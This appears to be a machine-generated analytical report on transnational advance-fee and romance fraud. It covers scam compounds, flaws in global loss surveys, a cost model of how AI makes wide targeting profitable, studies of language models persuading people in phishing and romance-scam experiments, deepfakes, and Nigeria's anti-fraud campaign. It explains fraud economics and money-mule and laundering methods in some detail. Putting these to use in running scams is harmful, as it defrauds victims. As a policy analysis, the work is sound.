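# What decades of cross-border action against online fraud teach about governing AI-enabled scams

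## How do advance-fee and romance frauds work, and why do they cross borders?

In advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a fee up front for a larger benefit that never comes, such as a share of a hidden fortune or an inheritance from a stranger. It is also called "419" fraud, after a section of Nigeria's Criminal Code. In romance fraud, the offender feigns a relationship to get money, sometimes by leading the victim into a fake investment ("pig butchering"). Neither is new. *Nigerian Advance Fee Fraud* (Smith, Holmes and Kaufmann 1999), a study for the Australian Institute of Criminology, mentions a Mr Monies of Sydney who in the 1840s paid a man to smuggle £20,000 worth of goods aboard a ship, though neither the goods nor the ship existed.

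Monies went to the police, and a court gave the swindler two months. That outcome is now rare, because since the 1980s the offender, the victim and the money have often been in different countries. Police, regulators and courts have responded for some forty years with prosecutions, treaties, raids, attempts to recall payments and, more recently, duties on banks and online platforms. Their results matter more now that AI can do much of the writing, speaking and impersonating.

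### Six steps, several countries

Advance-fee and romance frauds follow the same steps. The offender finds targets, contacts them, persuades them to pay, takes the payment, cashes out (converts the money into a form that is spendable and hard to trace) and launders the money by making its origin look legitimate.

When these frauds were run by letter, Smith and colleagues report, the fraudsters took names from telephone directories, business journals and newspapers. Their handwritten letters, often bearing counterfeit stamps, claimed that a sum of typically US$20–40 million had to be moved out of Nigeria, and offered the recipient up to 40% for helping. Real events made the story plausible. Nigeria's oil income had fallen in the mid-1980s, the military ruled for most of the period, and billions of dollars vanished from the treasury under General Sani Abacha. Once victims had handed over their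 bank details, the fraudsters asked them for money to cover taxes, audit fees, insurance and bribes. Some victims went on paying for years.

One victim, a businessman in Adelaide, sent money to Nigeria that he had raised by defrauding local investors of more than A$2.3 million. In March 1999 an Adelaide court sentenced him to six years. In July 1998 Australian customs officers intercepted a courier package from Nigeria containing 302 letters, ready to be posted in Australia to people in New Zealand, the Pacific and South East Asia. In the United States, a 1997 Secret Service case ended in the conviction of a Nigerian living in New Jersey who had received advance-fee proceeds. He had spent them on luxury cars for export to a big dealer in Lagos, which moved the value to Nigeria without a bank transfer.

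*A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes a pattern of romance fraud based on interviews with investigators. The report surveys fraud operations worldwide for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research network based in Geneva. A criminal network in Nigeria recruits young men and sends some of them to Cape Town or Johannesburg. From a rented house there, a small team writes to people abroad through dating sites and social media, using a tested script and true details of life in the city. The victim, in a third country, sends money to a South African account. A local money mule, someone whose account receives stolen money and passes it on, has opened the account for a fee, installed the banking app on a cheap phone and given the team the phone. Members withdraw the money at once and launder it by buying cars, expensive alcohol and designer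 clothes in South Africa, selling them, and putting the proceeds into cryptocurrency or Nigerian bank accounts. Luxury cars were also used to launder money in New Jersey in 1997.

Cheaper calls are one reason fraud crosses borders. Amerhauser and Goodwin point out that, before internet calling, the price of a foreign call kept most telephone fraud inside one country. Limits on law enforcement are a bigger reason. The victim's police have no powers in the offender's country, and the police there have no local victim pressing them to act. Some networks in Türkiye and Eurasia keep it that way by forbidding their staff to target locals. Offenders can also receive payments more easily through a third country. A transfer to South Africa raises less suspicion than one to Nigeria, and PayPal works in South Africa but not in Nigeria.

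These frauds don't have to cross borders. Prisoners in Colombia run frauds from their cells with little more than mobile phones and Facebook, and most don't speak the languages they would need to target victims far away. Fraudsters can talk to victims from anywhere, but somebody usually has to collect the money near the victim. Police raiding call centres in the Dominican Republic found lists of US area codes matched to the places the centres' cash couriers could reach. Cryptocurrency reduces the need for local collection, but less than its reputation suggests. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2025) found that 29% of surveyed people who had lost money had sent it by bank transfer and 11% through cryptocurrency.

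### Two kinds of network

The West African groups are loosely organised. The most organised are Nigeria's confraternities, student societies that grew into crime networks, and the best known of these is Black Axe. Their South African cells have about half a dozen members at most. These cells share scripts, forged documents and technical help with other cells, sometimes on other continents, and pass part of their takings up the hierarchy. One official told GI-TOC that members tend to declare their earnings honestly because earnings decide rank. Inside Nigeria, many fraudsters work from rented flats under a "chairman" who pays for rent and food, chooses the type of fraud and usually keeps 70% of the proceeds.

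A scam centre is a site where many workers run frauds as an organised business, and the largest are in South East Asia. KK Park, in Myanmar near the Thai border, covered 210 hectares and housed about 30,000 people in November 2024. Six companies each managed a zone, where fraud syndicates leased or bought space. GI-TOC (2026) estimates that traffickers have brought 300,000 people into the region's compounds, where managers punish missed targets with beatings and worse. Others work there willingly. INTERPOL (2025), the international police organisation, analysed its own notices from the previous five years and found trafficking victims from 66 countries, 74% of whom were taken to South East Asia. A typical investment fraud from such a compound begins as a friendship or romance. The worker then coaches the victim to buy cryptocurrency on a legitimate exchange and send it to a fake trading platform.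 Launderers move the cryptocurrency through chains of accounts to dealers who turn it into cash.

West African and Asian fraud operations are starting to mix. In December 2024, Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission arrested 792 people in a seven-storey building in Lagos, including 148 Chinese and 40 Filipinos. In April 2025, the authorities in Ghana freed 219 young West Africans from a centre in Accra that had held them by force, much as the Asian compounds do.

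### How much money?

Smith and colleagues put the letter-era total at US$5 billion stolen worldwide since 1989, a figure they took from the US Secret Service without giving a method. They also report that Australia Post confiscated about 1.8 million items, weighing 4.5 tonnes, in Sydney alone between August and November 1998. That is 2.5 grams each, about half the weight of a sheet of A4 paper, so either the count or the weight is probably wrong. The items stood out because of their forged postage, and nobody counted the letters with genuine stamps.

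Recent estimates of global fraud losses are far larger than earlier ones but not much more reliable. At the close of a summit on fraud in Vienna in March 2026, INTERPOL (2026) put global losses at US$442 billion. That same week, Amerhauser and Goodwin put losses for 2024 at more than US$1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's GDP. Both numbers come from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit in The Hague whose partner on both surveys, Feedzai, sells fraud-prevention software to banks. The Next Web's *The scam economy is now bigger than Denmark's GDP* treated the alliance's survey as corroborating INTERPOL's figure, although INTERPOL's figure came from that survey.

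The method changed between the two totals, so the apparent fall of more than half in a year may not reflect a real drop in losses. Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2024) surveyed 58,329 people and scaled their losses up to the world's population to estimate US$1.03 trillion. The 2025 edition surveyed 46,000 adults, scaled up only to the 42 markets they lived in, and dropped at least the top 2% of reported amounts. In its method notes, the Alliance advises readers to treat comparisons with earlier years "with caution".

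The arithmetic is simple enough to check for one country. Of 2,500 American adults, 558 said they had lost money. The alliance applied that share to the adult population and multiplied by the average loss. A year later Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), from a poll of more than 5,100 adults, came out with nearly the same total:

| United States | Global Anti-Scam Alliance, survey of early 2025 | Gallup, losses in 2025 |
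|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 22.3% | 5.8% |
| Victims | 59.6 million | about 15 million |
| Average loss (Gallup's by division) | $1,087 | about $4,500 |
| Total | $64.8 billion | about $68 billion |

The two surveys' totals agree only by coincidence, because one has four times as many victims as the other, with an average loss a quarter as large. Gallup's median loss was $500 and its average was about nine times that, so a small number of very large losses make up most of the money. Whether a pollster keeps or trims those few answers can decide the total.

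The victim counts are also doubtful. In the 2025 survey, about a third of the people who had encountered a scam ticked "romance/relationship scam". Taken literally, this means that one adult in five across 42 markets had, within a year, given money or personal details to someone posing as a lover, relative, friend or carer. That is hard to believe, and many respondents were probably counting attempts. In *Measuring What Matters* (May 2026), the Global Anti-Scam Alliance concedes that people forget amounts and sometimes count promised profits as money lost. Its new questionnaire separates encountering a scam, responding to it and losing money, and asks people who report large losses to confirm them. The alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026) puts the share of adults who lost money at 9%, down from 23% the year before, but this drop should not be read as progress against fraud.

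Even the improved method relies on a small number of victims. In the alliance's worked example, France, 129 of 2,410 respondents had lost money. Sampling error on that count alone is about 17% either way, without considering any error in the amounts lost. The published French total is €4.65 billion, but its inputs multiply to €4.56 billion, apparently because two digits were swapped.

None of these surveys measures cross-border fraud separately. INTERPOL referred to "organized fraud and scams", but respondents reported any scam, including online purchases that never arrived, and they can't know whether a gang was behind it. The surveys also leave out company losses. Regional estimates are no easier to compare. The Daily Star's *Scam losses in Asian regions up to $114 billion in 2025* (2026) reports a UN estimate that losses to transnational online scams in East and South East Asia, Australia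 and New Zealand have at least tripled since 2023. CNA's *Scam losses across Asia estimated at US$136.5b in past year* (2026) reports the alliance's own figure, which covers all kinds of scams in 13 Asian markets.

Police records miss most of these frauds. In the 1990s, fraudsters deliberately discouraged victims from reporting by inviting them to help smuggle money, which made them feel like accomplices. Smith and colleagues list fear of prosecution at home or in Nigeria, embarrassment, and fear of reprisals as reasons victims stayed silent. The fear of reprisals was reasonable, because 17 people had died in Nigeria since 1992 trying to get their money back. Offenders also took back the original documents, so even victims willing to testify had little evidence.

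Shame persists, but the reasons victims now give for not reporting are more practical. Among American victims who filed no formal report, Gallup found that 75% thought it wouldn't help them recover the money and 58% were unsure where to go. Most victims told someone, usually a bank or payment app, but only 13% of scams reached the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) or federal law enforcement. Gallup's full study, *United States of Scams* (2026), estimates losses at more than four times the amount in the commission's complaint data. Underreporting also makes police campaigns hard to judge, because a campaign that persuades more victims to come forward can raise recorded fraud even while actual fraud falls.

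### Displacement, and what counts as success

Displacement is the movement of fraud to another place, method or victim after enforcement, without an equal fall in the total. Smith and colleagues thought they saw it beginning in 1999, with offenders leaving Nigeria for Benin, Ghana, Cameroon, South Africa and other countries that would make recipients less suspicious. Their evidence was thin. It included an email from a man who said he was a Zairean in Benin with US$10 million in two suitcases, and a fraudster's claim about his location is weak evidence of where he is.

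Amerhauser and Goodwin give examples of fraudsters adapting to enforcement by changing their location, methods or victims. Scam compounds have appeared deeper inside Myanmar as scrutiny of the border has grown. When Russia brought in measures against faked caller numbers, fraudsters switched to SIM boxes, which route foreign calls through local numbers. Chinese police have warned of syndicates that now prefer foreign victims to avoid the Chinese authorities. In each case, one police force could truthfully report an improvement even though the fraud had continued elsewhere or in another form.

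Arrests, seizures, closed scam centres and confiscated letters measure what officials do, so judging whether they succeed requires counting victims and losses. When it launched its fraud assessment, INTERPOL (2026) reported a 54% rise since 2024 in fraud-related notices and support for more than 1,500 transnational cases. It also said that authorities regularly shut down scam centres, but that their leaders remain hard to identify. Closures may not achieve much because, as Goodwin says in GI-TOC's *New report shows how scam centres have become a global phenomenon* (2026), "new participants will not be in short supply" while the business model stays sound.

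Action against fraud can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce fraud. Closing a scam compound frees the people held in it, and a conviction may be justice for the victim. But an intervention has reduced fraud only if losses or victims fell, counted the same way before and after, and didn't rise by as much somewhere else. The global totals can't be used for this test because their method has changed in each of the last two years. The usable evidence is a single country's figures, compiled by one body using one method, compared with figures from the places the fraudsters might have gone.

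## What does AI change for a fraudster?

Fraudsters who target strangers waste most of their effort. They write to many people, a few answer, and most of those who answer realise it is a scam before they pay. AI changes how much work these failed attempts take, and a 2012 paper explains why that matters so much.

### Why scammers said they were from Nigeria

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012), a paper by a Microsoft researcher, reports that 51% of the scam emails on a website that collects them placed the money in Nigeria, and a further 34% placed it in another West African country. By then Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to people who typed the country's name, so Nigeria was one of the worst places a scammer could claim to be from. Since the scammers were already inventing stolen millions and secret deposit boxes, they could presumably have named a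 different country.

An implausible story saves the fraudster time. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that someone has to carry on by hand. A believable email would draw replies from many sensible people, who would take up that time and then back out. Nearly everyone ignores an absurd one, and the few who answer are the most likely to end up paying.

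Herley put this into an equation. For each person contacted, the fraudster's expected profit is

d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C

Here d is the share of people who can be defrauded, G is the gain from each of them, and C is the cost of pursuing somebody who never pays. The fraudster pursues a share t of the people who can be defrauded and a share f of everyone else. The first half of the equation is the money from victims, and the second half is the effort wasted on other people. The fraudster can only guess from hints who will pay, so any rule loose enough to catch more of the people who can be defrauded also catches more of everyone else, and t and f rise together.

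When d is very small, the losses from pursuing people who can't be defrauded can easily exceed the gains from those who can. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If 1% of people can be defrauded, for example, a success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failure. For the Nigerian emails, Herley guessed that d was perhaps 1 in 10,000 or lower.

The original equation counts people whose money the fraudster can't extract among the people who can't be defrauded. It helps to separate them, because banks and payment firms stop some transfers after the victim has agreed to pay. If k is the share of payments that get through, expected profit per person becomes

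d·t·k·G − (1 − d)·f·C

### A hundredfold fall in cost

Suppose a fraudster contacts one million people, of whom 100 (1 in 10,000) can be defrauded. Each of these possible victims would pay $2,000, and for now every payment gets through (k = 1). The fraudster can target narrowly, with an absurd email that draws in 10% of the possible victims (t = 0.1) and 0.01% of everyone else (f = 0.0001), or widely, with a plausible email that draws in 50% of the possible victims (t = 0.5) and 1% of everyone else (f = 0.01). A wasted pursuit costs $20 when a person does the writing and 20 cents when AI does. These numbers are illustrative.

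| | Narrow targeting | Wide targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 10 | 50 |
| Wasted pursuits | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Profit at $20 per wasted pursuit | about $18,000 | a loss of about $100,000 |
| Profit at $0.20 per wasted pursuit | about $20,000 | about $98,000 |
| Break-even k at $20 | 10% | none |
| Break-even k at $0.20 | 0.1% | 2% |

With human labour, the wide campaign loses money because it takes $100,000 from 50 victims but spends $200,000 on ten thousand people who never pay. At 20 cents a person, that wasted effort costs $2,000. A fraudster who uses AI only to run the narrow campaign more cheaply raises profit by about 11%. Nearly all the extra profit comes from switching to the wide campaign, which has five times as many victims.

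The two strategies lie close to a curve that Herley plots for a fairly skilled fraudster, one who could pick the likelier victim out of a random pair 95% of the time. On that curve, the fraudster profits most by pursuing about a fifth of the possible victims when a failure costs $20 and nearly nine-tenths when it costs 20 cents. At 20 cents, even pursuing all one million people roughly breaks even, so the email no longer needs to put anybody off. Advice to watch for ridiculous stories worked partly because fraudsters had a reason to tell them, and they lose that reason when conversation is cheap.

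Payment controls still work against the fraudster who uses AI, but less well. The human with the absurd email loses money once fewer than 10% of payments get through, while the wide AI campaign breaks even at 2%. If banks stopped 95% of payments, the human would lose money but the AI campaign would still make $3,000. If controls became tighter still, the fraudster using AI could return to narrow targeting and break even with only 0.1% of payments getting through. In this example, blocking payments therefore seems unlikely to make fraud unprofitable, but it could still reduce it. If banks stop 80% of payments, the wide AI campaign takes money from ten people and earns about $18,000, which is what the human fraudster earned when banks stopped nothing.

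Cheaper attempts also open fraud to people who couldn't previously afford repeated failures. Herley considers an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success each time. Such an attacker would run out of money before finding a victim about 60% of the time. At 20 cents an attempt, the same $10,000 buys 50,000 attempts instead of 500, and that risk practically disappears.

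For the same reason, a remedy Herley proposed in 2012 becomes much less effective. He suggested flooding fraudsters with plausible fake victims, much as hobbyists called scam-baiters already did by hand. If each fake victim costs the fraudster $20, 900 of them would wipe out the narrow campaign's profit, but at 20 cents each it would take 490,000 to wipe out the wide campaign's.

The model assumes a single fraudster with no competitors. Cheap AI is available to all fraudsters, and if many more people chase the same hundred victims, each will earn less than the table shows. The model also treats the risk of arrest as negligible, so it can't show the effect of prosecutions or raids. It omits the cost of cashing out, although money mules and launderers take a cut and AI can't withdraw banknotes. The version with k also ignores the time spent on victims whose payments the bank then stops, but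 that is a small amount here.

Two of the quantities held fixed may also vary. Someone who would dismiss a letter about a general's fortune might pay at once on hearing what sounds like their daughter's voice, in which case AI raises d. And C may never have been $20 for gangs that don't pay their workers.

### Can a machine do the talking?

The example assumes that AI is as good at drawing people in as the person it replaces. The quickest way to test this is with phishing, or tricking people into clicking a link or giving away their details. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people into four groups and sent each a different kind of email. Of those who got a generic phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who got an email that human experts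 had written for them individually. Emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself also got 54%, and those that a person had then checked and improved got 56%.

The AI matched the experts, and adding human help made almost no difference. The groups were too small to rule out the AI being somewhat worse than the experts, since each rate had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Clicking a link also doesn't mean someone will go on to pay. Still, the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be noise, and achieving it used to take an expert's time.

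Romance fraud takes weeks of conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can keep up a relationship. Volunteers were told that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person trained for six hours in tactics from scammers' own playbooks. The other was a language model with a similar invented life story and a similar plan for the week, and the volunteers didn't know it was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform used in a real fraud.

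The model got 46% of the volunteers to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model and rated it as more trustworthy overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference). The model's lead was clearest on emotional trust, while the difference in how reliable the partner seemed could have been due to chance. A few volunteers became suspicious. One asked whether the partner was using AI and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects.

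Only 22 of the 32 people who enrolled finished the study, so 46% and 18% are ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues call that difference significant but give a p-value only for the trust scores. An exact test on ten against four gives a p-value anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity tool, which may explain some of the gap. The study also didn't require anyone to hand over any money.

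The human side was probably weaker than in real life, too. The partners were university recruits doing this as part of their ordinary work, and the researchers point out that they lacked the months of practice and the desperation of a trafficked worker. On the other hand, the volunteers were mostly graduates and more at home online than many victims, and the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date. Over a week of text messages, a 2025 model seems to have done at least as well as a lightly trained person. That is enough in the equation, because a model that costs less than a person doesn't have to be more persuasive.

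### Is the machine cheaper?

It wasn't for the largest employers of scam labour, at least in 2025. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from South East Asian scam compounds between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level workers who had survived trafficking, and 30 were managers, launderers, smugglers or technical specialists. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the work that the experiment automated, contacting strangers and winning their trust, mostly from scripts.

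All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using a commercial chatbot every day. They used it to translate messages, polish the tone and draft replies. But none described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish. They said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI companies' fees for heavy use. Senior staff also took over every conversation when the victim was ready to invest, since a mistake then could waste weeks of work.

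The fall from $20 to 20 cents therefore describes some gangs better than others. A team in a rented flat in Lagos or Cape Town, whose members live on a share of the proceeds, has much to gain from software that can hold a thousand conversations, while a compound that pays its captives little or nothing has less. The researchers expect compounds to switch anyway as AI gets cheaper and police close buildings, because software doesn't need dormitories or guards. If they are right, raids would cause displacement by method, pushing the fraud into a form that is harder to raid.

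Translation may matter as much as cost. Insiders described using AI to write to people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. A fraudster who can write fluently in any language can contact more people, which can raise total profit because the equation gives profit per person contacted.

Police descriptions claim more than this evidence shows. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) warns that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, can already plan and execute entire fraud schemes. But the steps it lists belong to hacking and extortion: breaking into computer systems, picking out valuable data, calculating a ransom and writing the ransom note. They show that AI can run a long criminal operation with little help, but none of them involves persuading a victim to pay through a false friendship or a promised fortune.

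### Borrowed voices and faces

Romance fraudsters usually invent a person, while impersonation fraudsters pose as a particular person or institution the victim trusts, such as a bank, an employer or a grandson. AI helps impersonators by producing deepfakes, which are synthetic video, images or sound that imitate a real person. INTERPOL, citing the security company Group-IB, reports that criminals can now make a convincing voice clone, or audio deepfake, from ten seconds of recorded speech. It also reports a rise over two years in fake kidnappings, in which the offender demands a ransom and sends the family AI-made pictures or video of their relative, but it gives no count of cases.

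Most people can't reliably tell a real voice from an AI clone. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, 2025), volunteers who heard a real voice and its clone took them for the same person about 80% of the time. They identified a cloned voice as AI-made only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Volunteers in a listening test know that a voice may be fake and have no reason to panic. A parent who gets a call from what sounds like their sobbing child has neither advantage, though the parent knows the child's voice far better than a volunteer knows a recording.

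In the best-known case, in January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but was reassured by a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public footage, and that the fake colleagues had hardly interacted with the employee.

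Unlike a mass email campaign, the Arup fraud was a single attempt. It brought in US$25 million, so the fraudsters could have spent heavily on preparing it and still made a profit, and the low price of AI didn't matter. The deepfakes mattered because they persuaded someone who had already seen through the email to pay. The fraudsters still had to collect the money, however. All 15 transfers went to five ordinary bank accounts in Hong Kong, which somebody had to open or borrow.

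AI may be making that step easier as well. Banks and phone companies now let many customers open accounts remotely, and check who they are by comparing a face on camera with an identity document. An INTERPOL (2026) announcement reports that criminals in Africa combine real personal data with AI-made elements to create fake identities. It warns that these identities can get past even advanced biometric checks, and says criminals have used them to open bank accounts, take out mobile loans and register SIM cards.

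An account opened under an invented identity spares a fraudster the risks of a hired money mule, who can be arrested, talk to the police or run off with the money. It also doesn't lead investigators to a real person. It might also raise k, because a bank can't warn a recently invented customer or look into his history. Invented identities threaten every rule that depends on knowing who a customer is, including the checks that online platforms run on advertisers.

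INTERPOL doesn't say how many accounts criminals have opened this way or what share of attempts banks catch. Criminals beat identity checks before AI, and still do without it. INTERPOL describes a gang in South America that took over victims' phone numbers and got past biometric security with forged fingerprints. Banks could measure the problem at account opening, since they know how many applications they reject and how many accounts they later close for fraud.

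### Is AI-enhanced fraud 4.5 times more profitable?

In March 2026 INTERPOL announced that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The assessment behind the announcement presents the figure more cautiously, as an estimate. Its footnote leads to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments and sells its findings and software to governments and businesses.

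Scams that had paid Chinese vendors of AI tools in cryptocurrency took in an average of $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams with no such payments on record. Chainalysis made this comparison using the public record of cryptocurrency payments, as its head of cyber threat intelligence told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026).

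These figures are takings, before wages, tools and the launderers' share are subtracted, so they can't show which scams are more "profitable", the word INTERPOL used. The second group isn't really "traditional" either, because many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, as Burns Koven says, and Chainalysis can't see those purchases. If AI does increase takings, having AI users in both groups would hide part of the effect. The comparison also covers only cryptocurrency scams, which Chainalysis expects to total about $17 billion for 2025, roughly 4% of the $442 billion global total that INTERPOL uses.

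The biggest difficulty is that larger groups probably buy more of everything. Burns Koven reports that scams using ready-made phishing kits bring in 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those using social media accounts bought in bulk bring in 238 times as much. Buying a phishing kit won't make a lone swindler 688 times richer, so the likelier explanation is that big organisations buy the kits. If that explains most of a 688-fold difference, it could easily explain a 4.5-fold one.

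Her other numbers fit this reading. The scams linked to AI vendors received a median of $4,838 a day, against $518 for the rest, and an average of 35.1 payments a day, against 3.89, so both figures were about nine times higher. Dividing takings by payments gives about $138 per payment for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. A median divided by an average is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that the AI-linked scams collected many more payments of about the same size. Burns Koven takes the figures as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The first claim is plausible and is what the equation predicts, but payments that are hardly any bigger give little support to the second.

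An effect of this size isn't absurd, since a fraudster in the worked example increases takings fivefold by using AI to go from narrow to wide targeting. But a large gang that was already earning five times as much before it bought any AI would produce the same gap. Telling the two apart requires comparing each operation's takings before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, ideally alongside operations of similar size that bought nothing. Chainalysis could do this because blockchain payments are dated. Until somebody does, we can use the 4.5 figure to see which scams buy AI, but it is very little evidence of how AI affects their takings.

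Fraudsters also use cheap tools other than AI. In 2025 millions of Americans received fake text messages in the name of E-ZPass, a road toll system. According to Burns Koven, the gang used software from a Chinese-language vendor that offered hundreds of templates for fake websites, and the vendor's customers created about 200,000 sites with it in 20 days. Templates are an older way of cutting C, and they work without any conversation with the victim.

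### Is AI behind half of Africa's cybercrime?

INTERPOL's figure for Africa is harder to trace. In August 2026, INTERPOL announced that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrime across the continent. The number comes from its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of member countries. The announcement says 36 countries took part, but *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, says 26. The OCCRP article adds that police, national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities answered the survey, and that the data cover January to December 2025.

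So the 55% depends on what officials reported, and the announcement doesn't explain how INTERPOL turned their answers into a percentage. It could be a share of counted cases or an average of estimates, and an average might give a country with a handful of cases the same weight as Nigeria. The announcement also doesn't define "enabling". A cloned voice that tricks a company into paying would surely count, but so might an email that a chatbot had tidied up. The announcement's headline makes the weaker claim that AI is "linked to" more than half of cybercrime.

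The respondents also probably couldn't tell whether AI had been used. A chatbot's email looks much like one from a fluent writer, and INTERPOL itself describes AI readiness in African law enforcement as "alarmingly low". Officials with little training could miss AI where it was used, or assume it whenever the English was good. Cybercrime here includes ransomware and sextortion as well as fraud, so even an accurate 55% wouldn't be the figure for scams.

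The announcement also says that losses to cybercrime in Africa have more than doubled since 2024, from $192 million to $484 million, and names AI-assisted scams among the main causes. But $484 million is less than 1% of what Gallup's survey implies Americans lost to scams in 2025. Even allowing for the difference in incomes, African records must be missing most of the losses, so better reporting may account for some of the rise. The African survey is decent evidence that investigators there now come across AI regularly, but it doesn't measure how much of the money would have been stolen without AI.

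## What did Nigeria's campaign against advance-fee fraud achieve?

The most direct way to fight fraud is to prosecute the fraudsters in the country where they live. Nigeria has made two big efforts to do this, between 2003 and 2007 and over the past three years. Each came after the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, put the country on a public list of states with weak controls.

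### A harsh law and few convictions

Section 419 of Nigeria's Criminal Code makes it a crime to obtain property by false pretences. Smith and colleagues report that the Nigerian police received 14,378 complaints of this offence between 1987 and 1993, about 2,000 a year. In April 1995 the military government issued the Advance Fee Fraud Decree, which covered fraud against people in any country, whether the offender was in Nigeria or abroad. Courts could try offenders in their absence and punish them if they came back. Defendants had no right to bail and faced up to ten years in prison, with no option of a fine. A letter that had reached a victim counted as evidence of attempted fraud. Special military tribunals could hear the cases, and the High Court had no power to review their decisions. Smith and colleagues objected that these rules were unfair to defendants.

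The decree seems to have made little difference. Nuhu Ribadu, a police lawyer, was the first chairman of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), which began work in 2003. He writes in his 2010 memoir, *Show Me the Money*, that before the EFCC no civilian court in Nigeria had convicted anybody in a major case of fraud, money laundering or corruption. His claim leaves out military tribunals, and he has an interest in making the earlier record look poor. But his account is believable, because the victims were abroad and the fraudsters had money to bribe the police.

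### The blacklist

In 2000 and 2001 FATF reviewed 47 countries against 25 criteria and declared 23 of them non-cooperative. It added Nigeria to the list in June 2001, partly because Nigerian officials had barely answered its letters. According to Ribadu, the first letter went to the finance minister and ended up with a junior civil servant, who sent a half-hearted reply. Officials ignored the later ones. President Olusegun Obasanjo learned of the blacklisting only after one of his advisers heard about it at a meeting in Paris.

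Foreign banks were already holding up transactions by Nigerian banks and businesses and hesitating to lend to them, and in 2002 the US Treasury told American banks to take extra care with payments involving Nigeria. Zagaris (2002) reported in *FATF Issues Report on Non-Cooperative Countries* that FATF was threatening further measures unless Nigeria opened talks quickly. Obasanjo was also trying to persuade foreign governments to forgive some of the $30 billion that Nigeria owed them, which they were unlikely to do while the country was on FATF's list of non-cooperative countries.

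FATF's blacklist meant that Nigerian fraud and laundering also harmed Nigerian banks, which had trouble getting letters of credit. The banks had influence in Nigeria, while foreign fraud victims had no vote there and no influence over its police. FATF's criteria concerned money laundering, but the officials who drafted the new laws added fraud because it gave the country a bad name. Parliament passed the law creating the EFCC in 2002 and strengthened it in 2004, though Ribadu suspects that most members never read the bills.

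### What Ribadu thinks made the difference

When Ribadu took over the EFCC, it existed only on paper. He borrowed two offices from the privatisation agency and recruited 14 police colleagues he trusted. In its first week of operation, in late April 2003, the commission arrested more than 30 of the biggest suspected advance-fee fraudsters. They were easy to find because they flaunted their money, and they had little political protection.

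Ribadu's preferred charge was money laundering, which a new law had extended from drug money to the proceeds of any crime. A fraud conviction usually requires a victim who will testify, and these victims were far away, embarrassed and often missing the original documents. Bank records and a defendant who couldn't explain where the money came from could be enough for a laundering conviction. About 80% of the EFCC's convictions included a laundering charge. The sentences were only two or three years, but Ribadu thought that was long enough to disrupt a network. New rules also helped by requiring banks, car dealers, jewellers and others to identify their customers and report suspicious payments to a financial intelligence unit, which worked inside the EFCC from January 2005.

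Ribadu also credits the decision to put investigators and prosecutors in one agency, where neither could blame the other for a failed case. Chief judges could assign financial crimes to judges chosen for competence and honesty. A four-line amendment in 2004 stopped the High Court from suspending a trial while the defence appealed on side issues. Such appeals had prolonged some trials for ten years, and Ribadu says that most trials ended within a year after the change. The commission also opposed bail, since a defendant in custody has no reason to delay the trial.

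Ribadu preferred to telephone foreign police officers rather than send formal requests through two governments, which could take far longer. The EFCC flew victims to Nigeria at its own expense to give evidence. American and British agencies trained its staff, and foreign donors had given it nearly $40 million by the end of 2007.

Finally, the campaign depended on political protection. Ribadu writes that President Obasanjo disliked some of his methods but never obstructed him. Critics accused the commission of detaining people without charge and of targeting the president's enemies, both of which Ribadu denies.

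### The Banco Noroeste case

The largest fraud the commission took on had begun eight years earlier, in March 1995, when a man calling himself Tafida Williams, supposedly an official in Nigeria's aviation ministry, wrote to Nelson Sakaguchi, who worked for Banco Noroeste in São Paulo. According to *Chief Emmanuel Nwude & 6 Ors*, a case record published by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, Williams said that $39 million from a contract to build Abuja's airport had to leave the country. He offered Sakaguchi 40% for helping, the same share that many advance-fee letters offered.

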